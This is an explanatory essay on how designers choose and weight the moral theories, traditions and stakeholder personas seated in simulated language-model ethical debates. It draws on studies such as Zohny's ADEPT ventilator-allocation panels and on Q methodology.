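# Choosing which moral views get seats in a simulated ethical debate

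## How a simulated ethical debate works and what a seat gives a view

In a simulated ethical debate, several language-model agents discuss a moral question, each instructed to speak for a particular viewpoint. One agent may argue as a utilitarian, another as a Catholic bioethicist, and another as a nurse on the ward affected by the decision. They respond to one another and, in many designs, vote. Researchers run these debates to study how models handle moral disagreement and to give students practice in ethical discussion. Some also hope that hospital boards and policy teams will use them to see how an argument might go before having it themselves.

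Someone has to pick the participants before the debate starts. A *view* is what an agent represents, which can be a moral theory, a moral or religious tradition, or the position of a *stakeholder* (a person or group that the decision affects). A *seat* is one agent's place in the debate, and the seated agents together form the *panel*. Every design has a *seat rule*, which sets how many seats each view gets, even if the rule is just an unwritten "one each". A different choice of seats can change the verdict, or change only who supports it and why.

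### Personas, turns and verdicts

A language model is a program that takes text as input and generates a continuation. Each agent in a debate is a language model, called the *base model*, with standing instructions. Developers usually put these in the system message, which comes first in the input and steers every reply. The instructions that tell the model which view to represent and how to argue for it are called the *persona*. When designers use the same base model for every seat, as they often do, the utilitarian and the nurse differ only in their instructions.

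*Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a system for group ethics lessons, found that simply instructing an agent to adopt a deontological perspective often produced underspecified replies. It used written characters instead. The deontologist became Hoon Park, a philosophy student with a background in political science, and the care ethicist became Yeon-Su Song, a social welfare student who has volunteered in her community. The agents then took more distinctive positions. However, the seat no longer stands for the theory alone, since nothing in care ethics requires a degree in social welfare, and a reader cannot easily tell which of Song's arguments come from the theory and which from her biography. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) goes further, building its 500 personas from random combinations of six personal attributes, with no moral theory written in as such.

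The model keeps no memory between turns, so the program that runs the debate must paste the earlier speeches into each new prompt. The shared transcript can be very plain. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), it lists each round's number, followed by each speaker's name and words. The prompt template in *Debate or Vote* (2025) includes the agent's own latest answer and those of the other agents, with an instruction to treat them as advice when revising.

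Turn order is a separate choice, and it can affect how readily a participant changes its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. In the synchronous format, all agents answer at once, then read one another's answers and may revise their own. In the round-robin format, they answer one after another, so later speakers have already read the earlier answers. Both formats stop when the agents agree or after four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of disputes in synchronous debates, but in round-robin debates it conformed strongly to verdicts that others had already given. These agents had no assigned viewpoints, and a persona with firm commitments might yield less. Still, the result suggests that a participant's stubbornness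 or flexibility may come from the debate format rather than from the moral view it represents.

A debate can end in several ways. The simplest is to count the agents' answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents answer, then revise over a set number of rounds after seeing the others' latest answers, and a program takes the majority answer. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* stops a two-agent exchange early once the agents' ratings of the dilemma are similar. In other designs, a single agent ends the debate by ruling on the case or summarizing the discussion.

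### Voice, reply and vote

A seat can give a view's representative a chance to speak, a chance to reply, and a vote. Many designs grant all three together, so it is easy to overlook that they can be granted separately.

A view has voice when its arguments enter the record that other agents read, and it can have more or less of it. *Ethics Training Agents* normally runs with a participation rate of 0.5, and its designers had to raise the rate to 1.0 in testing to make every agent contribute to every section. Limiting how much of the transcript agents see can also reduce a view's voice. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), each agent in a five-agent committee saw only the last fifteen arguments, about three rounds' worth. Over twenty rounds, agents stop seeing an opening argument fairly early unless someone repeats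 it.

Reply is the chance to answer what others have said, including about one's own view. An agent that speaks only once, near the start, cannot correct later misreadings of its view or answer later objections. In a round-robin debate with a single round, the first speaker has a voice but no reply, while the last speaker can respond to everyone. Two views with one seat each and equally long speeches may therefore still be on unequal terms.

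Of the things a seat can give a view, a vote is the easiest to count, but a design can withhold it from nearly every seat. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. Four of the agents (a resident, a radiologist, a neurologist and an anesthesiologist) only gave reports. A deputy then presented options and objections to the chair, and a rehabilitation physician assigned to speak up for non-surgical care could respond. The chair alone decided. The researchers generated the reports once and reused them word for word, changing only the personas of the chair and the deputy. The chair chose to operate at once in 57% of runs with no persona, 93% with an autocratic persona and 2% with an avoidant one.

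The advocate of non-surgical care could speak and reply in every one of those runs, but this did little to keep the outcome steady when the chair changed. This result calls for some caution because the deputy's conduct changed along with the chair's, and because surgery remained the eventual plan in 88% to 100% of rulings, so the personas mostly affected its timing. Still, a designer who gives a view a seat but no vote should not assume that its arguments will bind whoever has the vote.

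An agent's voice can also matter more than its vote when its argument changes how the others vote. A second seat for the same view always adds a vote, but it may add very little to the argument if both agents have the same persona and base model, since they will tend to make the same points.

### The moral theories that usually hold the seats

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In the classic version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on people, not because someone promised. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, utilitarians believe the purpose of morality is to make life better by increasing good things such as pleasure.

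Deontologists hold that people have duties, and that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. In Immanuel Kant's version, an act is permissible only if everyone could follow the principle behind it without contradiction (summarized in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, 2026).

Virtue ethicists begin with character. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, summarizes their test as what a virtuous person would do in the situation and why. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds the theory's central idea, practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a situation requires when no rule settles it.

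Care ethicists judge an act by how well it meets the responsibilities that come with relationships, especially toward people who depend on others. They give context more weight than universal rules or totals of good and bad outcomes.

### The ADEPT debates

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) put several of these theories on a panel and then changed part of the panel. His system, ADEPT, stores each persona in a plain text file that anyone can open and edit. The file lists the persona's moral commitments, the questions it tends to ask and a reading list, and it becomes the agent's system message. Each seat gives a view an opening statement, a chance to reply in the rebuttals and one vote in a secret ballot. Another agent then summarizes the debate.

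The case comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. A hospital has 32 ventilators and 58 patients who need one, so 26 people must go without at any given moment. The agents had to choose among four policies:

1. Dynamic prognosis: ventilators go to the patients most likely to survive, staff reassess every 48 hours, and a patient whose outlook collapses loses the machine to someone else.
2. Clinical ranking with an equity lottery: prognosis decides, and a lottery that slightly favors people from deprived areas and health service staff breaks ties.
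3. One-shot allocation: prognosis decides once, and the patient keeps the ventilator unless treatment becomes futile.
4. Instrumental-value boost: the same as dynamic prognosis, with extra points for essential workers.

Each panel had six seats. Four personas sat on both panels: a consequentialist, a front-line intensive care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist took the other two seats in the first debate. In the second, Zohny replaced them with a Kantian deontologist and a "legal arbiter" who spoke on the law. The ballots came out as follows.

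| Policy | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | 2 (nurse, consequentialist) | 0 |
| 2. Clinical ranking with equity lottery | 4 (disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist) | 4 (disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter) |
| 3. One-shot allocation | 0 | 2 (virtue ethicist, deontologist) |
| 4. Instrumental-value boost | 0 | 0 |

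The equity lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, but only the disability-rights advocate supported it both times. The verdicts alone would not show that the swap had made a difference.

Zohny gives the debaters' reasons in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a plain-language account of the study. In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist argued that dynamic prognosis would save more lives and that safeguards could make it humane. The disability-rights advocate and the care ethicist objected to taking a ventilator from a patient who already had one and suspected hidden bias in the prognosis scores, while the Catholic bioethicist thought that active withdrawal came too close to intentional killing. In the second debate, the legal arbiter argued that policies 1 and 4 risked breaking British law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights,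 which protects the right to life. The nurse now voted for the lottery, citing the legal consequences of withdrawal. So did the consequentialist, after counting lawsuits, moral injury to staff and loss of public trust among the harms. The virtue ethicist moved the other way, joining the Kantian in support of one-shot allocation on the ground that duty and good character forbid disconnecting one patient for another's gain.

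So three of the four continuing personas changed sides. Zohny writes in the abstract that all four changed their final positions, but the disability-rights advocate voted for policy 2 both times. The agents cast no opening ballot, so a "change" here means that a persona voted differently in two separate debates, and nobody observed an agent being persuaded to change a vote it had already cast.

The new agents' own votes explain only part of the change in the tally. If the four continuing agents had voted as they did the first time, adding the legal arbiter's vote for policy 2 and the deontologist's for policy 3 would have given a tally of 2-3-1-0, and the lottery would have won with half the votes. The actual tally was 0-4-2-0. The difference comes entirely from the continuing agents, whose personas had not changed. Zohny attributes it to the newcomers' arguments, and the speeches give him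 some support, since the nurse's new reason is the point the legal arbiter had introduced.

Alternatively, the agents might have voted differently on a second run anyway. Models pick their words partly at random, and Zohny ran each panel only once, with one language model, so he has no measure of how much the same panel varies. Other work suggests that it could vary a good deal. Bai and colleagues ran each case three times with a chair that had no persona, and all three rulings matched in only half the cases. Shimao and colleagues repeated committee runs at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next word, and the runs still drifted apart. In the scenario they examined most closely, the distance between runs grew by about 2% a round when agents on the same base model had no roles, and by 5% to 6% when each had a role. ADEPT also uses a same-model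 panel with distinct personas. In committees that mixed base models, however, roles reduced the drift. Shimao's committees also talked for twenty rounds, far longer than Zohny's, so small differences had less time to grow in his.

Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem either. Shimao and colleagues used a set-up where exact reruns gave identical transcripts, but when they reworded the case without changing its facts or options, the final recommendation often changed. Committees whose members judged independently were often less sensitive to the wording. The chance to reply, which is much of the point of a debate, seems to be one of the things that amplifies these accidental differences.

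Other features of the ADEPT study complicate the comparison. Two personas left and two arrived at once, so the ballots alone are not enough to separate the effect of losing the care ethicist from that of adding the lawyer. The wording of policy 2 also leaves open whether doctors may withdraw a ventilator. Agents who opposed withdrawal could support policy 2 by assuming that it did not allow withdrawal, as the Catholic bioethicist apparently did, or they could insist on policy 3, which rules withdrawal out except where treatment is futile. That ambiguity may partly explain the virtue ethicist's shift. The agents could not amend the wording because the four policies were fixed, whereas in the moral parliament, a philosophers' model of decision under moral uncertainty, delegates of rival theories bargain before they vote.

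Zohny reports that personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist, or gave dubious figures for quality-adjusted life years, the unit in which health economists combine length and quality of life. Such errors are especially worrying from a seat like the legal arbiter's. If the other agents treat its confident statements of law as settled, the seat has far more influence than its one vote in six, and a mistake can rule out two policies for the whole panel. Later experiments, such as *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), examine whether agents' starting positions carry through to the result.

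Zohny picked the personas. In his Uehiro Oxford Institute account, he asks who should decide whether a persona represents the view it claims to, and suggests some form of peer review. He also wants tools that would point out missing voices, such as an indigenous health advocate, without whom certain injustices might never come up.

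## Listing the candidate views and deciding which to admit

Suppose a hospital is considering software that scores emergency department patients using their age, symptoms and records, so that staff see those with the highest scores first. The board wants a simulated debate on whether the hospital may use such software. Somebody has to list the views that might get a seat, and a list that suits one purpose may not suit another.

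### What the debate is for

If the board wants to hear arguments it has not thought of, the list should be varied, and it hardly matters how many people hold each view. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) defend this position for human assemblies in *Discursive Representation*, arguing that policy gets better criticism when every vantage point is present, whatever its following, and that even one nobody holds can help. They also draw on Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization, which found that a group whose members already lean one way tends to move further that way as it talks. A panel that mirrors a lopsided population may therefore keep the board from hearing the objections it most needs to hear.

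If the chair of the board has to make the decision herself and is unsure which moral theory is correct, the debate helps her act under that uncertainty, and the list should contain the theories she finds at all believable. These can include a theory with only a handful of academic defenders, but not a popular view that she has considered and rejected.

A health authority might instead use the panel to represent the people of its district. The list must then match what those people think, and textbook theories are a poor guide to that. The Food Ethics Council, in its *Ethical Matrix* (2019), a guide to a worksheet for ethical decisions, doubts that anyone could act consistently as a strict utilitarian or Kantian, since people blend theories with intuition and cultural influences. The authority needs evidence about local opinion, including its inconsistencies.

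If the aim is to protect affected parties, the list starts with the people who will live with the result, and it should include those who are few, absent or unable to speak for themselves. A patient with a rare condition that the software scores badly belongs on it, even though no opinion poll would identify her. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how people and language models allocate transplants, gives a reason not to leave the list to the model's defaults. It warns of "stakeholder mismatch", where a model's behavior reflects its training or its developers' assumptions instead of the values of the communities affected.

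These aims soon conflict. A view that most of the district holds for familiar reasons is essential to a panel meant to represent the public but nearly useless to a board looking for new objections. A designer with several aims should decide which one determines the list, or run more than one panel.

### Theories, traditions and stakeholders

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong, and its content doesn't depend on whether anyone in the hospital has heard of it. A tradition, such as Catholic bioethics, is a body of teaching that a community has handed down and argued over. It has authoritative texts and living members, and it often allows for more than one theory. A stakeholder's role doesn't come with a body of teaching. A designer who knows that a woman works as a triage nurse knows what she stands to gain or lose, but not which moral theory she accepts, if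 any.

The kind of view a persona represents affects who can correct its mistakes. A philosopher can check the utilitarian persona against the literature. Catholics can object if the Catholic bioethicist persona misstates their teaching, and only nurses can tell the designer whether the nurse persona's worries resemble their own.

Many panels mix all three kinds, as Zohny's did, which makes votes hard to interpret because a nurse may also be a consequentialist. Zohny's nurse and consequentialist voted together in both ventilator debates, and in the first they gave the same reason. A reader who treats them as separate views will see agreement between clinical practice and moral theory, when the panel may have given one moral outlook two votes. If the persona specifies only a job, the model also has to supply the nurse's moral outlook from whatever its training associates with nurses, so the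 panel includes a view the designer didn't choose.

A legal adviser fits even less well, because she reports constraints. If Zohny's legal arbiter was right about English law, every agent needed to know that law before the debate began. Knowing it still wouldn't settle whether withdrawing a ventilator was wrong, since the law can permit wrong acts and forbid decent ones. Giving the adviser a vote treats a fact everyone relies on as one opinion among six. The law belongs in the case description, once a real lawyer has checked it.

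The bioethicist Ben Mepham proposed the ethical matrix, a grid whose rows are interest groups, such as consumers, food producers and farm animals. Its columns are the principles of respect for wellbeing, autonomy and justice. Each cell prompts a question about one group under one principle. For the triage software, the question for patients and autonomy might be whether patients know that a program ranked them. Schroeder and Palmer, in *Technology assessment and the ‘ethical matrix’*, suggest adding future generations to the groups and replacing justice with solidarity. They find the matrix helpful for gathering facts but much less helpful for weighing the problems it uncovers. That weakness matters little at this stage, because a designer can use the matrix to find candidates and leave the weighing to the debate.

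Giving each combination of stakeholder group and moral theory its own agent soon becomes unwieldy, since five groups and four theories make twenty seats. If votes will be counted, it is cleaner to seat only theories or only stakeholders and supply the other as material. Agents representing theories can read a description of what each group stands to lose, and agents representing stakeholders can answer questions drawn from the theories. Mixing the two kinds does less harm when only the arguments matter, because a duplicate view wastes some speaking time but does not distort a vote count.

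### Textbook lists and lists of affected people

The quickest source of candidates is an ethics textbook. *MoralReason* (2025), which trains models to reason within a given moral framework, uses utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics for all 680 of its scenarios. A list like this is easy to defend, and each theory has a large literature to draw on when writing a persona. But the list stays the same whatever question is being debated, and this one leaves out care ethics and religious traditions.

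Historians and social scientists have compiled lists of views on particular issues, and these often come closer to what people argue about. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite Robert Brulle's study of environmental politics in the United States, which distinguishes seven environmental outlooks, from wildlife management to ecofeminism, and an opposing one, "manifest destiny". They also list at least four ways of understanding crime. People who see crime as psychopathology favor retribution, those who see it as rational choice favor deterrence, those who emphasize its social causes favor social policy, and those who emphasize the offender's dislocation from society favor restorative justice. A panel with those four views would debate sentencing better than one with only a Kantian and a utilitarian.

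Another way to find candidates is to ask who the decision affects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) prompts a model to start with the people who carry out the decision or feel its effects immediately, then move outward to people one or two steps removed, to institutions and communities, and to anyone whose future options will narrow. The model must find at least six distinct parties and state in one sentence what each has at stake. In *Ethics Training Agents*, a student proposes stakeholders, and a model classifies each as direct, indirect or excluded and groups similar ones together. For the triage software, patients and nurses are direct stakeholders and relatives are indirect. People who cannot answer the intake questions in the hospital's language could go under "excluded".

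Lists made this way grow long, so it matters which views are cut. In *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating the harms of AI systems, GPT-4 first proposed a large number of roles. The researchers then settled on four for each domain, based on pilot feedback and practical considerations. For disease diagnosis, the four were the patient, marginalized patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. The list has no doctor or nurse, so a hospital that copied it for the triage software would leave out the person who has to act on the score.

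One criterion for shortening the list, from the Food Ethics Council, is that an interest group should have "ethical standing", meaning that it deserves moral consideration in its own right. Farm animals meet this criterion even though they cannot speak, and in the hospital case patients and nurses plainly meet it too. A software company certainly has an interest in the decision, but it is less clear that it has ethical standing apart from the people who work there.

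### Mapping what people think with Q methodology

Two patients with the same illness can disagree completely about the software, so a designer can't learn what people think from a list of who is affected. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose representing *discourses* instead. A discourse is a shared way of making sense of an issue. It includes assumptions about what exists, who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another, as well as favorite metaphors. A discourse is different from a social group or an interest. Women may hold several discourses about an issue that affects them, and a single person may draw on more than one.

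To find the discourses on an issue, they recommend Q methodology, a technique for mapping points of view. A study runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers collect several hundred statements about the issue from discussion groups, newspaper letters, radio phone-ins, speeches and similar sources.
2. They choose between 35 and 60 of these, making sure to cover different elements of a discourse, such as who can act and why.
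3. Participants sort the statements into an order from "most agree" to "most disagree".
4. Researchers correlate the participants' rankings with one another and use factor analysis, a statistical method for summarizing many correlations, to extract a small number of typical rankings. Each typical ranking represents a discourse.
5. They calculate each participant's *loading* on each discourse, which is the correlation between that person's ranking and the typical one.

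An invented example shows the arithmetic. Three people rank five statements about the triage software from +2 (most agree) to −2 (most disagree).

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital should use whatever saves the most lives. | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Tired staff make worse mistakes than software does. | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Patients have a right to know that software ranked them. | 0 | 0 | +2 |
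| A nurse should always be able to overrule the score. | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Scores based on old records will repeat old neglect. | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Every ranking uses the same five numbers, which average zero and have squares that sum to 10. The correlation between two people is therefore the sum of the products of their numbers, divided by 10. For Ana and Ben this is (2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.8. The correlation is 0.2 for Ana and Chloe, and −0.2 for Ben and Chloe. Ana and Ben share an outlook that puts results first. Chloe's outlook is different because she wants someone to be answerable for the ranking, though she is no more worried about biased records than they are. A designer who had listed only "supporters" and "people worried about bias" would have missed her view.

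Real discourses are less tidy than this. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a study of Russian political opinion in the late 1990s that found three discourses. Supporters of "chastened democracy" remained committed to democracy despite its failures, supporters of "reactionary antiliberalism" regretted the end of the Soviet Union, and supporters of "authoritarian development" rejected both the Soviet past and the present in favor of growth under a disciplined autocracy. The participant closest to the first discourse, a public relations manager, had a loading of 70, where 100 would be perfect agreement. A teacher had the highest loading on the second, at 59, and a student and a construction worker tied for the highest on the third, at 60. Even the best available representatives fitted their discourses only partly, and occupation alone would not have shown that the student and the construction worker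 belonged together.

Q methodology shows the range of shared viewpoints, not how common each one is. According to Participedia, an online reference work on public participation, a random sample brings no particular benefit for this reason, and people with no interest in the topic produce less meaningful rankings. The method therefore suits a board that wants varied arguments. A health authority can also use it to learn which views its public holds, but would need a survey to learn how many people hold each. A survey alone would be a poor start, because it can miss a marginal view its designer did not think to ask about.

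Dryzek and Niemeyer want to use the results to fill a *Chamber of Discourses*, a deliberative body with members for every relevant discourse and about 15 to 20 citizens for a single issue. They would look for people with high loadings, and would seat more than one per discourse so that a view does not suffer because its only speaker is inarticulate. They worry, though, that choosing the person who fits one discourse best looks rather like selecting for extremism. People who draw on several discourses may be better at reaching a verdict, while those committed to one may be better at generating ideas. One suggestion is to run two chambers side by side, one of extremism and one of moderation.

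A simulated panel does not need a human to represent each discourse. The designer can build a persona from the discourse's typical ranking, using the top statements as its commitments and the bottom ones as claims it rejects. The designer can then have the agent sort the same statements. A low correlation with the typical ranking shows that the persona does not match the discourse. This is a better test than asking whether the agent sounds convincing.

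The chamber gives some power to whoever runs the study, since researchers choose the statements and interpret the factors. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that it could empower "an unaccountable social scientific elite". They suggest using only statements from ordinary political talk, involving citizens in the analysis, and describing each discourse in plain language so that the people thought to hold it can say whether the description fits them. These precautions would work equally well for a simulated debate, but they take time and money, which is one reason many designers skip the study altogether.

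### Letting a model propose the roster

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debates among language-model agents, found in searches up to July 2025. The studies described 151 distinct debate systems, of which 53.6% had no specified personas. Designers assigned personas by hand in 28.5%, and a program generated them to suit the task in 17.9%. Designers therefore chose the personas in roughly three in five of the systems that had them. Most of the 151 systems tackled general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where personas matter less than in ethics, so the figures describe ordinary practice in the field rather than ethical debates.

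Motger and colleagues observe that choosing perspectives by hand requires prior assumptions about which ones are relevant, while generating them automatically makes the whole debate depend on the generating step. They also found that researchers rarely test persona diversity as a separate variable, so the literature gives little guidance on which differences between personas improve a debate.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policy debates that builds its own panel. Its Agent Builder turns the policy scenario into a set of personas. A language model proposes the relevant demographic axes, such as age and income, and a value system for each persona, or the user supplies both. Another component can search the web beforehand for background on the scenario. The agents then debate, and separate report modules assess the resulting proposals under different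 value systems, including established philosophical traditions and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

The developers hold that the roster must contain at least the prominent conflicting voices, because a later stage cannot recover a missing one. A report module can apply Kantian standards even if no Kantian took part, but only to proposals that someone made in the debate. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report no test of how often the Agent Builder misses a voice that matters. They warn that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models whatever the personas say, and that users should not treat the results as a consultation with the population. The option to supply the axes is therefore important, because a user who knows the district can add what the model left out.

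*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents EthosAgents, a system for health questions that follows a stricter template. Each persona has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. The "Public Health Steward", for example, values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian, stresses the duty to reduce harm to the population and speaks for public health systems. A model receives the situation and instructions to generate six perspectives that differ clearly in all of these respects. Another model writes a comment of about 180 words for each persona. The personas never debate. In the mode most relevant here, a main model combines their comments into one answer.

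The researchers tested that mode on health scenarios that come with a list of relevant values, rights and duties, and measured how many of these the final answer covered. When the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the final answer, coverage rose with the number of personas, but not by much after the third.

| Personas | Coverage of listed values, rights and duties |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.01% |
| 2 | 40.38% |
| 3 | 43.70% |
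| 6 | 44.27% |

The same model without any personas covered 32.41%. The details in the template also helped, since coverage with six personas fell to 36.35% when each had only a name, a core value and a right or duty. Still, more than half of the listed considerations were missing from the final answer. The main model may have dropped some that the personas had raised, so coverage is only an indirect measure of the roster. Personas reduced coverage with two of the seven models tested, from 38.60% to 30.17% with Gemma-7B and from 26.70% to 21.14% with ChatGPT.

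One failure that Zhong and colleagues analyze involved refusing to share junk food with a morbidly obese person. At least three of the six personas reasoned from health in slightly different words, and the roles included "Food Owner" and "Bystander", which hardly anyone would recognize as social positions. Asking for six different perspectives produces six labels, whether or not the case has six sides. The template also varies the theory, role and emotion together, so a reader cannot tell which of them produced an argument. A generated roster works better as a list of suggestions for a person to merge, cut and extend.

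### Views that most people find abhorrent

A thorough search will turn up views that the designer would rather not seat. In the hospital's case, someone may hold that people with severe learning disabilities should wait longest because their lives are worth less.

The best-known test for excluding such views comes from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls calls people reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them when others do. Reasonable people also accept that honest, intelligent people can reach different conclusions on moral and religious questions, so they don't use political power to impose their whole outlook on others. A view doesn't have to be true or popular to pass, so utilitarians and Catholics can both pass while thinking each other badly mistaken. The view about disabled patients fails because nobody could offer it to those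 patients as a fair term of cooperation.

Rawls designed this test for justifying basic political principles, and it works less well as a rule for admitting views to a debate. It relies on an idea of citizens as free and equal, which some of the excluded people dispute. A designer might simplify the test to "no seat for a view that denies someone's moral standing". That sounds harmless for a debate about a hospital queue, but debates about abortion or animal experiments are largely about who has moral standing, so the rule would settle that question in advance.

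The case for hearing abhorrent views is that good arguments need opposition. Dryzek and Niemeyer appeal to John Stuart Mill's idea of a "Congress of Opinions" and to the Devil's Advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. They note that the Church named many more saints after John Paul II abolished the office. Mill wanted people to hear an opposing case from someone who actually believes it. A simulated panel cannot offer that, and a persona whose author despises the view is likely to argue for it poorly.

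Few people would defend making disabled patients wait longest, but an algorithm that ranks patients by the years of life a treatment is likely to gain could have much the same effect where a disability shortens life. Stating the abhorrent view openly also gives the hospital's panel a practical reason to check for this.

However, giving a seat to the view that some group counts for less has drawbacks. It lends the view some respectability, especially if a report lists it beside the others, and a vote gives the view influence over the result. Members of that group may read the transcript. If the purpose of the debate is to protect affected parties, including that group, seating the view works directly against it.

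The panel's purpose can settle many of these cases. If the panel stands in for a public, the designer misrepresents that public by omitting a common view because she finds it ugly. Someone acting under her own moral uncertainty has no reason to include a view she finds wholly unbelievable. If a board wants arguments, it is usually sensible to let the panel hear the objection without giving it a vote. Dryzek and Niemeyer's standards for political rhetoric offer a way to frame it. Speakers must avoid coercion and connect a particular group's interests to general principles, and Dryzek and Niemeyer think the second requirement could curb the rhetoric of racist demagogues. Because such a standard governs how an agent argues, the designer has fewer views to ban.

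The greatest danger is that the designer chooses views according to personal taste. Majority opinion is not a safe guide either, since majorities have at times found religious toleration and legal homosexuality abhorrent. People also tend to find their opponents' views less reasonable than their own. A designer can limit the damage by writing down the ground for exclusion before compiling the list, and then asking someone with different politics to apply it. If the two disagree about a view, distaste may be the reason for excluding it, and the view should at least get a hearing.

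### A list for the triage algorithm

Suppose the hospital's board wants to hear objections before it decides, and nobody will count votes. The list may then mix different kinds of seat holder, as long as each holder is likely to contribute an argument that no other would. The methods above might produce these candidates.

| Candidate | Source | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Textbook | Seat. Asks whether patients do better with the software than with nurses alone. |
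| Kantian deontologist | Textbook | Seat. Asks whether staff owe each patient a reason for the wait that the patient could understand. |
| Virtue ethicist | Textbook | Seat. Asks what happens to clinical judgment when nurses get used to following a score. |
| Care ethicist | Textbook | Seat. Asks what a frightened patient loses if triage becomes data entry. |
| Patient from a marginalized group | *ECHO* | Seat. Asks whether the records understate the needs of people who received less care in the past. |
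| Triage nurse | Asking who is affected | Seat. Asks who takes the blame after overruling the score, or after obeying it. |
| Future patients | Schroeder and Palmer | Seat. Asks whether today's rankings will enter the records that train the next version. |
| "Someone must be answerable" | Invented Q study | Merge with the Kantian, whose persona can borrow its plainer language. |
| Local religious tradition | Knowledge of the district | Ask the hospital's chaplains whether it would add an argument. |
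| Healthcare institution | *ECHO* | No seat. The board already knows its own interests. |
| Developer | *ECHO* | No seat. Supplies technical facts, which someone independent should check. |
| Legal adviser | Zohny's second panel | No seat. The legal limits go into the case description. |
| "Disabled patients should wait longest" | Search for opposing views | No seat. The utilitarian must answer whether the score would have this effect. |

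This leaves seven seats. The reasons in the right-hand column are guesses about what each agent will argue, and a trial run may prove some wrong. If the virtue ethicist and the nurse both use their turns to discuss the loss of clinical judgment, the board can drop one of them.

A different purpose would change the table considerably. A chair acting under her own moral uncertainty would keep the theories she finds believable and move the nurse and the patients into the case description. A health authority representing its public would replace the theories with the discourses found in a real Q study, even if none resembled a textbook theory. If the panel were meant to protect affected parties, the board would seat patients and staff and would have to look harder for people who are easily missed, such as those who cannot follow the intake questions or who give up and leave before anyone sees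 them. It should also ask some of them what they would want a persona to say on their behalf.

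## Equal seats, and when two versions of a view count as one

The simplest seat rule gives every listed view the same number of agents, usually one. Zohny followed it in both ventilator debates, giving each of six personas one seat and one vote. *Ethics Training Agents* also follows it, with one care ethicist, one deontologist and one pragmatist. Neither design accounts for how many people hold a view or how likely it is to be true.

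### The case for one seat each

If a board wants to hear arguments, one competent agent per view is often enough, because a good objection to the triage software doesn't get better when a second agent repeats it. But a single agent may misstate its theory or forget its best point, with no second agent to correct the error or fill the gap. Running the debate several times reduces that risk without changing the balance between views.

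Equal seats also let the designer avoid a dispute about weights. Allocating seats by popularity would require a survey and a decision about whose opinions count. The designer could instead allocate them by *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that a theory is correct, but she would need somebody's credences, and philosophers disagree widely about those. Anyone can check an equal allocation by counting. It still involves weighting, though, because every view the designer left off the list has a weight of zero.

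Equal seats most benefit views that few people hold. A view held by 2% of people would probably have no agent on a ten-seat panel that mirrored the public, but with one of six equal seats it has a sixth of the votes. That suits a board looking for neglected objections, but it is harder to defend when votes decide the outcome. A 4–2 result on such a panel shows only that four of the six listed views favor a policy, not how many people favor it or how likely it is to be right.

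### The argument from ignorance

A more ambitious argument is that equal seats are the correct weights for someone who doesn't know which view is right. Suppose the designer has no reason to think any of four theories more likely than the others. An unequal allocation would then favor some theory for no reason, so each should get a quarter of the seats. This argument relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one to another.

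The result depends on how she divides the list, even though she is equally ignorant either way. The theory that looks only at consequences gets 25% if she writes "utilitarian, Kantian, virtue ethicist, care ethicist", but 50% if she writes "consequentialist, non-consequentialist".

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example. Sophie must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different theories. Her 60% splits into 30% for each, as it should, because she has learned nothing in utilitarianism's favor. If she had started from complete ignorance and given each theory on her list equal credence, the same discovery would have raised her total credence in utilitarianism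 from a half to two-thirds.

A defender of the principle could answer that it applies only to distinct views, but then she needs an account of which views are distinct. Designers are also rarely completely ignorant about which views are plausible. A designer who has already excluded some views as unbelievable has opinions about plausibility, and she would need to explain why she has none about how the remaining views compare.

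### How division changes a view's share

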